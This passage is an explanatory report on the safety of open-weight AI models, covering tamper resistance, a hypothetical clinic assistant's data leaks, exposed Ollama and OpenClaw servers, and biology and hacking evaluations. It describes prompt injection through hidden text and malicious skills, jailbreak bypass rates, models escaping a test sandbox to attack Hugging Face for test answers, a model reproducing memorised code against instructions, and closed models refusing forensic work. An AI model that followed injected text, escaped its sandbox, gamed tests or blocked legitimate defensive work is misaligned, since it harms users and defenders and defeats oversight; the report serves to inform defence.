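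Some newer proposals aim to confine a dangerous ability to one part of the model during training. The developer could then publish the model without that part and give the complete version only to trusted users. Other proposals would encrypt the weights so that a model runs only with the developer's permission, although it would then no longer be open in the usual sense. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that the first idea was proven only at small scale and that nobody had yet demonstrated the second on a model near the frontier.

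These methods could still be worthwhile if they made attacks much harder. But an attacker needs to succeed only once and can then share the result, so the average difficulty of an attack matters less than how hard it is for the most capable person willing to try.

### What developers say they have done

Casper and colleagues examined how far developers report using such measures. In October 2025 they chose the most popular model family from each of the ten most downloaded organisations on Hugging Face that had released a language model that year. They added six families of image and video generators that other researchers had linked to deepfakes. Then they searched the developers' technical reports for five kinds of safety measure.

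| Measure mentioned | Language models (of 10) | Image and video models (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after deliberate tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Ways to identify copies and adapted versions | 0 | 0 |

Even the first row gives developers too much credit. The reports for Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 each had no more than three sentences on filtering, and only the report for IBM's Granite had a whole section. Some of the longer passages were about later stages of training, where filtering probably gives less protection. The reports for DeepSeek R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of the five measures. Only OpenAI reported testing a deliberately altered model.

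The survey counts only the safeguards that developers documented, and some may have done more. It also leaves out separate filters, which Alibaba, IBM and Nvidia had all published. But an undocumented safeguard is of little help to a clinic choosing between models, because the clinic can't know that it exists or whether it will survive fine-tuning.

Casper and colleagues think companies have little incentive to do better. Research on these safeguards is risky, and a determined attacker can defeat any of them with enough effort, so a company gets limited credit for investing in one. Practice has improved somewhat since the survey. Z.AI let outside security specialists examine GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights in 2026, and then helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, which asks developers to test their models after tampering and to plan for the most capable version anyone could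 make from them.

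## What new problems appear when code, weights and tools are assembled into a working system?

A developer can test a model thoroughly before release and still know little about the products people will build with it. Specialists in system safety, the branch of engineering that Paris and Rismani applied to openness, have long dealt with a similar problem. Nancy Leveson of MIT, a pioneer of the field, summed up their view as "Safety is a system property, not a component property" (quoted in Understanding Society's *System safety engineering*, 2014).

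Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that reliable parts do not guarantee a safe system. An engineer can learn how reliable a valve is by examining it, but not whether the plant is safe, because that depends on what the valve is connected to. They also cite the Mars Polar Lander, whose legs produced a stray signal when they unfolded during descent. The programmers had been told that such a signal meant the craft had landed, so the software shut off the engines. The spacecraft crashed even though its legs and software had both worked correctly.

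A system can also be safe when one of its parts is unreliable. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) gives the example of AI weather forecasts in aviation. Some forecasts are wrong, but live measurements correct them and pilots train for sudden changes.

### Is safety ever a property of the model?

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor applied this principle to the misuse of AI, in AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*. In one of their examples, a phishing email that urges someone to open an attachment looks like ordinary office correspondence. The harm comes from the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. The model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences, such as scanners that check incoming mail, to be placed where attacks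 arrive.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever anyone does with them, so a model should refuse to make them. They originally put non-consensual sexual images of adults in the same category, but changed their minds when a reader pointed out that a model can't determine whether the person consented.

Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements don't help anyone choose between the two. Open weights strengthen his reply because, as *Tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* points out, a bad actor can remove the surrounding software and still have the model's knowledge. Developers can limit that knowledge by filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did with biology.

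*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety question. Upstream safety covers what a model can do in general, such as whether it can explain how to make a bomb. Downstream safety covers how a system behaves in a particular setting. Whether a clinic's patient records stay private is a downstream question, which no one can settle by testing the weights.

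### How a patient's record can leak

Suppose a small clinic wants an assistant that answers staff questions and drafts letters. An IT contractor assembles it from an open-weight model, a search index over the patient notes, a logging service and an email tool, and tests each part. The model gives sound answers and refuses harmful requests. The index finds the right notes, the logging service loses nothing, and the email tool delivers every message to the right address.

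One patient's notes mention that she is being treated for depression. In the clinic's records system, only her doctor and nurse can open them.

To build the index, a program reads all the notes, cuts them into short passages and stores each passage with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. A search can then find relevant passages even when they use different words from the question. The program needs access to every note, and unless it also copies each note's access rights, the index has no record of who may read which passage. A receptionist then asks which of tomorrow's patients might need a longer appointment. The index returns a passage about one patient's depression, and the model summarises it accurately for the receptionist, who could not have opened the original note.

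The record can also leak when an authorized person asks for it. When the patient's doctor requests a summary, the system sends the model a prompt containing the request and the relevant passages. The logging service saves the whole prompt to help the contractor trace faults. The contractor's technicians can then read part of the patient's notes, and this copy remains even if the clinic deletes the original.

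The third leak begins with a referral letter that arrives as a PDF. Somebody has added an instruction in white text on the white page for the assistant to find this patient's notes and email them to an outside address. The doctor sees a normal letter and asks the assistant for a summary. The model receives the clinic's standing instructions, the doctor's question and the letter as one stream of text. It can't reliably distinguish instructions from material to read, so it may follow the hidden one. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Access rights don't prevent it, because the doctor is allowed to read the notes and send email.

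| Where the record leaks | Check | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Apply the user's access rights before any passage reaches the model | The contractor builds the check; the clinic decides who may see what, and tests it from a receptionist's account |
| Logs | Record who asked and which notes the system used, but leave out the text or delete it within days | The contractor configures the service; the clinic decides what to keep |
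| Incoming document | Block the email tool while the model is working with outside text, unless a person approves the message | The contractor limits the tool; the clinic's staff approve messages |

Telling the model to keep notes confidential is a poor substitute for the check on the index, because a cleverly worded question may get around the instruction. Switching off the logs isn't a good solution either, since the clinic would have trouble finding out what went wrong after an attack. MITRE (2026), an American nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, recommends logging as one defence against hidden instructions that get into an assistant's memory. It also recommends narrow permissions for each tool and human approval for risky actions.

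Human approval can become a formality. A receptionist who has to approve eighty messages a day will soon stop reading them. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) draws on Leveson's argument that operators' errors are products of their working environment, and warns that organisations may blame frontline staff for failures they had little control over. The clinic would do better to require approval only for messages to addresses outside a short list of known ones. The approval screen should show the recipient and the full text.

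The contractor missed these leaks because it tested only whether each part did its job. Dobbe recommends starting from the states the system must never be in, such as one where someone can read a patient's notes without the right to. The designers then work out what limits on the software, the staff and the organisation would prevent those states, and make somebody responsible for each limit. Assigning responsibility matters because Widder and Nafus found that people who build one part of an AI system tend to assume somebody else is dealing with the risks.

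All three leaks could occur with a closed model too, but closed services usually come with some filters, as François and colleagues note, while a clinic that runs an open model has to add its own. Running an open model also means the notes can stay in the building and the model won't change without warning, so the contractor's tests remain valid until the clinic changes something.

### The software that loads and serves models

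Running a model on the clinic's own computer requires files and programs from strangers. Some model files use a Python format called pickle, which can contain commands that the computer runs when it opens the file. Safetensors, a newer format, stores the weights without commands, so the contractor should insist on it. But weights stored in a safe format can still be untrustworthy. François and colleagues mention PoisonGPT, a model altered to spread misinformation, which its makers uploaded to Hugging Face. The contractor should download models from the original developer's account and check that the file matches the fingerprint published there.

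The program that runs the model usually relies on many smaller packages, and whoever controls one of them can add harmful code, as an attacker did with XZ Utils. The contractor can reduce this risk by using a fixed version of every package, reviewing updates before installing them, and giving the program no access to files it doesn't need.

Server setup mistakes are more common than sophisticated attacks. Ollama, a popular open-source program for running models on one's own hardware, has no built-in password check, but a normal installation accepts connections only from the same machine. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ollama in the Wild* that the standard instructions for its ready-made Docker package open it to other machines, and many tutorials tell users to do the same so that coworkers can connect. Unless a firewall blocks them, anyone on the internet can then use or delete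 the model.

Xu and colleagues scanned the internet for such servers every day for a year. The daily count rose by about half, from 10,473 on 14 February 2025 to 16,059 on 13 February 2026. Over the year they saw 152,137 different addresses, about a quarter of them on only one day and a tenth on at least 90 days. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports 175,108 servers over 293 days, and Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) put the number at about 300,000 in May 2026. Totals collected over many months overstate how many servers are open at once, partly because one machine can appear under several addresses, so the daily count is a better guide.

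Nearly half of the servers in the SentinelLABS scan advertised that their models could use tools, for example to run code or contact other systems. SentinelLABS considers this the most serious risk. If such a server is connected to a search index, a stranger who finds it can ask for a summary of the documents without having to break in. If the clinic's contractor followed a tutorial that left the server exposed, anyone on the internet could have the same access as the doctor.

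Few operators upgrade servers that have known flaws. Xu and colleagues took five such flaws and followed the addresses that were running affected versions. By the end of the study, at most 2.9 per cent had upgraded. Between 30 and 65 per cent had disappeared, so at least three in ten were still online with the old software. Old versions became less common for most of the flaws, but mainly because new servers arrived with newer software. Whether an old version can be exploited depends on how the operator has set it up.

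In May 2026 the security company Cyera announced another flaw in Ollama, which let a stranger read the program's memory with three requests and no password. Like Heartbleed, it made the server return data from beyond the intended area of memory. GCVE's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) lists users' prompts, system prompts and settings among the data in that memory. The clinic's prompts contain passages from patient notes, so this flaw could expose them even if the logs held no text.

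Hosting companies could warn customers whose servers are open, and ten of these companies account for 47 per cent of the exposure that Xu and colleagues measured. Ollama's developers could also choose safer defaults. Servers in people's homes are harder to deal with because, as SentinelLABS points out, nobody has a contractual right to step in. SentinelLABS also could not classify the network behind nearly a fifth of the servers it found.

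### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on a person's own computer and acts through their files, messages and accounts. According to Tenable's *Agentic AI security*, it was first called Clawdbot, then Moltbot, and its name changed because of a trademark dispute with Anthropic. It became very popular in late January 2026. Adversa AI's *OpenClaw security 101* (2026) says that more than 100,000 developers gave it their credentials within weeks, and that the number of installations open to the internet grew from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. Techzine reports a SecurityScorecard scan that found exposed control panels at 28,663 addresses. Attackers could have taken full control of the computers running 12,812 of the installations.

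MITRE investigated four cases. In the first, dated 25 January, a security researcher found hundreds of open control panels for OpenClaw. The researcher could read the credentials for connected services in OpenClaw's configuration file. By typing requests into the chat, the researcher also gained full control of the container OpenClaw ran in, which is a partly isolated section of the computer.

The next case involved skills, which are add-ons that users share through a public registry. Researchers published a skill with a hidden prompt that could make the assistant run any code. They also exploited weaknesses in the registry to push the skill's download count above 4,000 within an hour, which made it look trustworthy. This was a demonstration, but criminals used the registry too. Hive Security's *OpenClaw AI agent security crisis 2026* reports 1,184 malicious skills, a fifth of the total.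 That count comes from a security blog and may not be exact, but a large number is plausible because, according to Adversa AI, anyone with a week-old GitHub account could publish to the registry.

The company DepthFirst found that users of the assistant OpenClaw could lose control of their computers by clicking a single link. The linked page stole the token that identified the owner to OpenClaw, connected to the assistant, turned off its confirmation requests and ran commands on the machine. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that people who had kept OpenClaw off the internet were also vulnerable, because their own browser made the connection. The university knew of no confirmed widespread attacks of this kind.

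In MITRE's last case, researchers at the company HiddenLayer put instructions in a web page and disguised them with the markers OpenClaw used for its own control messages. When OpenClaw read the page, it ran a script that added the attacker's instructions to its future system prompts. The attacker could then keep sending it commands. The clinic's referral letter works in much the same way, but it steals one set of notes rather than giving the attacker lasting control.

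Anyone could read OpenClaw's code, but people adopted it much faster than reviewers could examine it. More reviewers might have caught the one-click flaw sooner, but they could have done little about the control panels that people left open when setting up their own computers, or about the malicious skills that strangers added later. Other weaknesses were design choices. OpenClaw stored credentials as plain text and let the same assistant read untrusted web pages and run powerful commands. MITRE concludes that the most dangerous attacks on such systems may come from abuses of trust, configuration and autonomy as well as low-level bugs.

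Public code was more useful for repairs. OpenClaw's developers fixed the one-click flaw with version 2026.1.29 in late January, a few days before the public announcement on 3 February. Cyera later found four more flaws that attackers could combine to steal data and plant backdoors, and a patch followed on 23 April. Researchers could study the code without asking permission, and anyone could check what each patch changed. Specialists find flaws in closed products too, so it is hard to say how many of these flaws they would have missed without the code.

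The patches protected only the people who installed them. ThaiCERT's *Claw Chain Vulnerabilities in OpenClaw Could Lead to Data Theft* cites an estimate that between 65,000 and 180,000 OpenClaw servers were open to the internet. An ordinary patch also cannot stop a language model from treating text on a web page as an order. MITRE recommends addressing this with filters and strict limits on what the assistant may do after reading untrusted material. In February, MITRE was still investigating how to stop such attacks from changing the assistant's settings or escaping its container.

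### Open safety tools and their gaps

The clinic can download some of its safeguards instead of writing them all. One option is a guard model, a separate and usually smaller model that checks requests and answers for harmful content. Simpler filters look for patterns such as patient numbers, and shared tests let developers compare models on the same questions. A free guard model can run on the clinic's own computer, so the clinic doesn't have to send patient notes to another company for checking. François and colleagues also mention PAPILLON, which uses a local open model to write questions for a closed one without passing on private data. The clinic could use a tool like this to get help from a stronger model while keeping the patient's identity private.

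A guard model is a weak defence on its own against someone who can keep trying. Suppose it has an independent 95 per cent chance of catching each letter with hidden instructions. If an attacker sends 20 such letters, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. Openness can help the attacker, since anyone can download the same model and guard and test letters until one works. According to the International AI Safety Report, people may also be able to use open models to find weaknesses in similar closed ones.

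The second Columbia Convening, held in November 2024, examined which safety tools developers of open systems had and lacked. François and colleagues report that many tools duplicated one another or didn't work together, which made them expensive to use. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* adds that there was no standard way to compare filters across languages and types of content, and that existing tools often reflected Western concerns. A clinic whose patients write in Somali or Vietnamese might therefore have to test several filters itself, with few ready-made tests. Many developers also lacked the tools and expertise to remove child abuse images from training data, although LAION had cleaned its dataset a few months earlier with help from child protection organisations.

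The convening found that defences against prompt injection were limited, and OpenClaw's troubles more than a year later suggest that this had not changed much. It also drew attention to attacks whose steps look harmless separately. Searching for a patient's notes and sending an email are both normal requests. A guard that checks one step at a time will approve both, even when the email sends the notes to a stranger. To catch this, the system has to track where information came from and where it is going.

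The convening focused on accidental harm and on misuse by people with little skill, and left advanced attacks for separate work. As an example of accidental harm, François and colleagues describe speech-to-text tools that sometimes invented medical treatments when doctors used them to record consultations. If the clinic added such a tool, an invented treatment could enter a patient's notes, and the index would later retrieve it as fact. A content filter would be unlikely to flag a polite, plausible sentence about medication, so the doctor would have to catch the error by reading the transcript before saving it.

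## How much risk does an open release add compared with a closed one?

All three leaks in the clinic's system could have happened with a closed model, so they don't help anyone decide whether to publish a model's weights. That decision depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to that from closed models and tools already available. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed a way to assess it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Several of the 25 people who wrote the paper worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, such as Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, but their method can also support a case against openness.

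### Six steps, applied to software flaws

One of the group's worked examples is the use of AI to find flaws in software automatically. Its six steps go like this:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and how. Here the attackers range from lone hackers to states, and they use a model to search for flaws they can exploit.
2. Work out how much risk exists without open models. Attackers already had automated tools, such as programs that feed software odd inputs until it crashes, and well-funded attackers used them routinely.
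3. List the existing defences. Companies can run the same tools on their own code, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw is not enough to get in.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk. In early 2024 the group knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded with an open model. It also doubted that closed services would reliably spot such users, because many people have good reasons to look for flaws.
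5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt. Researchers had already used language models to improve a popular testing tool, and Google used them to explain what malicious files do.
6. State the assumptions. The group assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

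Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Using the same steps, they reached the opposite conclusion about sexual images of real people, because open image models had already done a lot of harm and victims had few defences. They also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against the six steps and found six incomplete. Researchers disagreed so much partly because they had often examined different parts of the problem, though being incomplete did not make those studies wrong.

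The method isn't enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only threats that somebody has thought of, and it leaves out the benefits of a release and what people lose if the model stays closed.

### How small increases add up

Marginal risk can be misleading if developers compare each model only with the one before. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of some kind of attack by 5 per cent. Each developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference. But after ten releases the risk is 1.63 times what it was at the start (1.05^10), and after twenty it is 2.65 times, even though nobody decided to accept an increase of that size.

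Wallace and colleagues, who assessed gpt-oss for OpenAI, warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a dangerous level without any obvious jump. They recommend considering absolute risk as well as the risk each release adds.

One reply is to measure every release from the same starting point. Kapoor and colleagues allow comparisons with older technology such as web search, a starting point that stays the same when somebody publishes a new model. If developers measured from there and agreed to stop at a 20 per cent increase, the fourth release in the example would exceed the limit. But they would have to agree on both the starting point and the limit, and Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that such shared baselines are often difficult to establish.

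The calculation also assumes that defences stay the same. If defences instead cut the risk by 5 per cent after each release, the total risk after ten releases is about 2.5 per cent lower than at the start. Cuts like these may be realistic for software, where defenders can fix flaws, but they are much less realistic for someone whose face appears in abusive images.

A third reply is that the increases may not accumulate. An attacker will usually pick the most useful model available, so ten models of similar ability may add little more risk than one. On this view, only a model better than the best existing one adds much risk, and withholding a weaker one achieves very little. This is reasonable for a single release. But every developer can make the same argument, as with the deepfake developers' argument that the genie was out of the bottle, and the best open model still improves each time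 one of them releases a slightly better one. Marginal risk is therefore a good measure of what one release changes, but someone also has to track the total risk.

### Biology: the tests of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as a skilled attacker could. Wallace and colleagues assumed the attacker was a team that had millions of dollars' worth of computing power and could adapt the model, but couldn't train a comparable one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to solve biology problems using a web browser. In some of these problems, gpt-oss had to find mistakes that another model had inserted into laboratory instructions.

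They compared the result with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed, and with three leading open models.

| Compared with | Result for the altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| o3 (closed) | One point better on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the others; about equal on tests by the nonprofit SecureBio |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open), with web browsing | About 3 to 5 points better on SecureBio's tests |
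| DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking (open) | Generally the best on OpenAI's tests, sometimes by a margin too small to be meaningful |
| Human experts | Still worse at finding errors in laboratory instructions |

On most of the tests, at least one existing open model scored about as well as the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI planned to publish. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the work and concluded that even the altered model did not reach the level OpenAI calls "High", at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI then released gpt-oss.

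OpenAI did not give the other open models the same malicious training as gpt-oss, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them, which made gpt-oss look riskier by comparison. But it may also have underestimated what gpt-oss could do, because its researchers used fairly simple tools and small datasets and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's training data. OpenAI was also assessing its own product, and it kept the altered weights private, which was sensible but makes the results hard for outsiders to check.

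A larger uncertainty is whether written tests predict what people can do in a laboratory.

### Biology: the trial with 153 novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help novices do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Over eight weeks, each participant could attend 39 four-hour sessions and worked without an instructor on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

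Only four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed all three tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent of the internet group, but the difference could have been due to chance. The AI models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

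Too few people finished for the trial to rule out that AI makes a difference. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. With the lower numbers, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. Combining the results of all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 times, a slight hindrance, to 2.62 times. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and for 21 of the 22 recorded stages, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached that stage.

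The trial compared AI with the internet, so it did not measure what openness adds. All the models were closed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but participants used them without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions, as someone could use an open model at home. The result is therefore somewhat reassuring about novices using open models as capable as the closed models of mid-2025.

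Open models have since gone beyond that level. In July 2026 CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had similar overall abilities to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released four months after the trial ended. The trial also involved beginners, while OpenAI's tests assumed a skilled and well-funded team, so neither result can replace the other. Zhang argues that before developers test a model, they should describe the attacker they have in mind, including the attacker's knowledge, money and time. Otherwise two developers may reach opposite conclusions about the safety of similar models because one considered misuse by a student and the other considered misuse by a state.

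### Hacking: tests and real attacks

Kapoor and colleagues' low estimate of the added risk for software flaws dates from early 2024 and no longer holds. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind leading closed models on hacking and biology tasks in a 2026 test by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the offensive hacking tasks or the biology tasks with possible harmful uses.

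GLM-5.2 refused nothing even when people used it through Z.ai's own service. Z.ai could have trained the model to refuse more, or put filters in front of it, as its American competitors do. So the difference between GLM-5.2 and a model like Claude is due to Z.ai's choices as well as the open weights. If Z.ai had kept the weights private and run the service the same way, attackers could have got much the same help, although the company could have monitored them and closed their accounts.

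More careful training would have helped only for a while, because people remove the safeguards that training adds to open-weight models and share the altered versions. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that a search of Hugging Face for "abliterated" models, which have been altered to stop them refusing requests, returns more than 8,000 results.

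Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, was a considerable advance. The security company Irregular tested it on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that it completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and again refused nothing. OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten attacks in a separate assessment, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, but the two sets of attacks were not identical.

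Test scores can exaggerate a model's ability to find new flaws. Irregular also planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 per cent of the successful runs it examined, the model had used code it remembered from training, which can reveal where the code was changed. Closed models do this too. In further tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular had told it not to.

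But memory can't explain everything. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes tests in which Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3 to look for unknown flaws. In one session the model found several in a web browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. With a smaller version of the model, the researchers turned two known flaws into a working attack for $20.40 and with 20 minutes of human attention. Anthropic sells closed models and competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this result, but outsiders can download GLM-5.3 and check the findings.

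Price also affects marginal risk, since attackers can make many more attempts with a cheap model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a long simulated attack using several models and published the costs in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At listed prices, a run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro did not get as far as the others.

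Criminals appear to use whichever models they can get, open or closed. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described some attackers who used cheap open models and others who used illicitly resold access to closed ones. Open models therefore now play a part in real attacks, whereas Kapoor and colleagues could not find any such cases in 2024. But counting every attack that involves an open model would overstate the risk that open release has added, because some of those attackers would otherwise have bought resold access to a closed model.

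### What closed models fail to prevent

Keeping a model closed lets its developer prevent misuse, but only if the developer acts. In early 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. Grok ran on xAI's own servers, so the company could have blocked these requests from the start, which the developer of a downloaded image model can't do. It restricted the feature only after a public outcry. Until then, Grok was no safer for the people pictured than the open models that others were already using for the same purpose.

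Even companies that try to prevent misuse do not always succeed. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers found more than 60,000 successful ways around the safeguards of AI models. In *A Safety Report*, researchers at Fudan University and elsewhere tested closed models including GPT-5.2, which behaved safely 92 per cent of the time on standard tests. When the researchers tried to defeat the safeguards, the worst-case safety rates fell below 6 per cent. A fair estimate of marginal risk therefore has to compare an open model with closed models as people can use them in practice, including when their safeguards are bypassed.

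OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a different kind of failure, since no outsider was misusing the models. *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026) reconstructs the events from the two companies' statements. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must turn a real software flaw into a working attack. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters normally applied to customers' requests. The test environment allowed network access only for installing software packages.

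The models found flaws that let them out of this environment, then attacked Hugging Face to get the answers to the test. They used a malicious dataset to run code on one of its servers, collected passwords and other credentials, and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI said its own models had done it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

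The unreleased model did damage outside OpenAI even though nobody had published its weights. Being closed did make it easier to find out who was responsible, because OpenAI had records of its tests and could connect them to the attack. If a stranger had run similar agents on an open model, Hugging Face might never have learned who it was.

Hugging Face had trouble investigating the attack with closed models. Its staff first tried to analyze a huge log of the attackers' actions using leading models through their developers' services. According to CBS News, Claude Opus and Fable were among the models that blocked the work. The log was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone preparing one. The staff then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines, and it helped them work out what had happened. They also didn't have to send stolen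 credentials and other sensitive material to another company.

Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, similarly argued in a letter that month that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Anthropic did not sign, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a few days later that open weights were at least as likely to make safeguards harder to develop. The case is good evidence that an open model can be very useful to a defender in an emergency. But Hugging Face specialises in running such models, and a hospital under attack would probably have neither the hardware nor the staff to run one. Closed services could also reduce the problem by approving security teams in advance for less restricted versions.

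The kind of monitoring that hindered Hugging Face has also caught people who may have been dangerous. In 2026 Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". It said it had banned the accounts, reported them and used what it learned to improve its safeguards. It could do this only because the conversations took place on its own service.

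It is hard to judge how much danger this averted, because Anthropic cannot count the people it missed, and work that could support a weapon is often far from producing one. People who lose their accounts can also switch to an open model, so the benefit of monitoring closed models depends partly on how far behind the open ones are. A ban is a serious setback if the best open model is much weaker, but mostly just delays them if it is nearly as good.

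### How far behind open models are

Government testers in Britain and the United States measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases.

| Open model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
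| GLM-5.2 | AISI, long simulated attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap has since narrowed. The long simulated attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, with no defenders, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI gives this comparison less weight than the one based on the 70 short tasks because it uses fewer tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

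AISI warned that these results might not predict how soon open models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Those two models, both from April 2026, had brought some of the largest improvements in hacking that AISI had ever seen. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos because it was so good at turning software flaws into attacks.

At first open models seemed well short of this level. In July the American and British institutes tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, on ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks about attacking a web browser. CAISI scored it at 32 per cent for partial progress, which was better than GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its own choosing, while the best closed models did so on an average of 20 tasks with their safeguards off, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

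GLM-5.3 came out the following month. When Anthropic ran it on ExploitBench, it produced complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. People could therefore download a model that nearly matched Mythos Preview on this test about four months after Anthropic had decided that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. ExploitBench covers only one browser component, and GPT-6 Astra's much better results in Irregular's simulations suggest that closed models are further ahead on long attacks. But the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, also put GLM-5.3 about four months behind leading American systems in hacking.

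### What a few months' delay can buy

AISI describes the gap as preparation time. While only closed models have a certain ability, defenders can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers get an equally capable model without safeguards. This works only if the closed models' developers give defenders access and the defenders act on what they find. The 500 most popular sites installed the fix for Heartbleed within two days, so four months would be ample for organisations like these. But many of the exposed Ollama servers were still running versions with known flaws at the end of a year-long study, and their owners would probably gain little from a few more months.

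The delay helps defenders less in biology. A company can install a software patch in an afternoon, but a government that wants better disease surveillance or larger stocks of vaccine will need years. If a model could give someone decisive help with a biological weapon, four months would be too short to build most of these defences, and the case for never publishing its weights would be much stronger than it is for a model that finds flaws in browsers.

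A delay also has to be long enough for the work people want to do in it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, while giving selected security partners early access. Two weeks may be enough to find the worst flaws in a few important programs, but probably not to write and install the fixes. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, then sometime between April and July 2027 anyone will be able to download models as good at hacking as the best closed ones of December 2026.

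## How do developers and governments decide what may be released openly?

The developer alone usually decides whether to publish a model's weights. In July 2026, much of the technology industry argued publicly against restrictions after reports that American officials might stop companies from using Chinese open-weight models.

### The July 2026 letter and its critics

The industry's joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Mozilla. Willison counted 235 by 2 August (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026).

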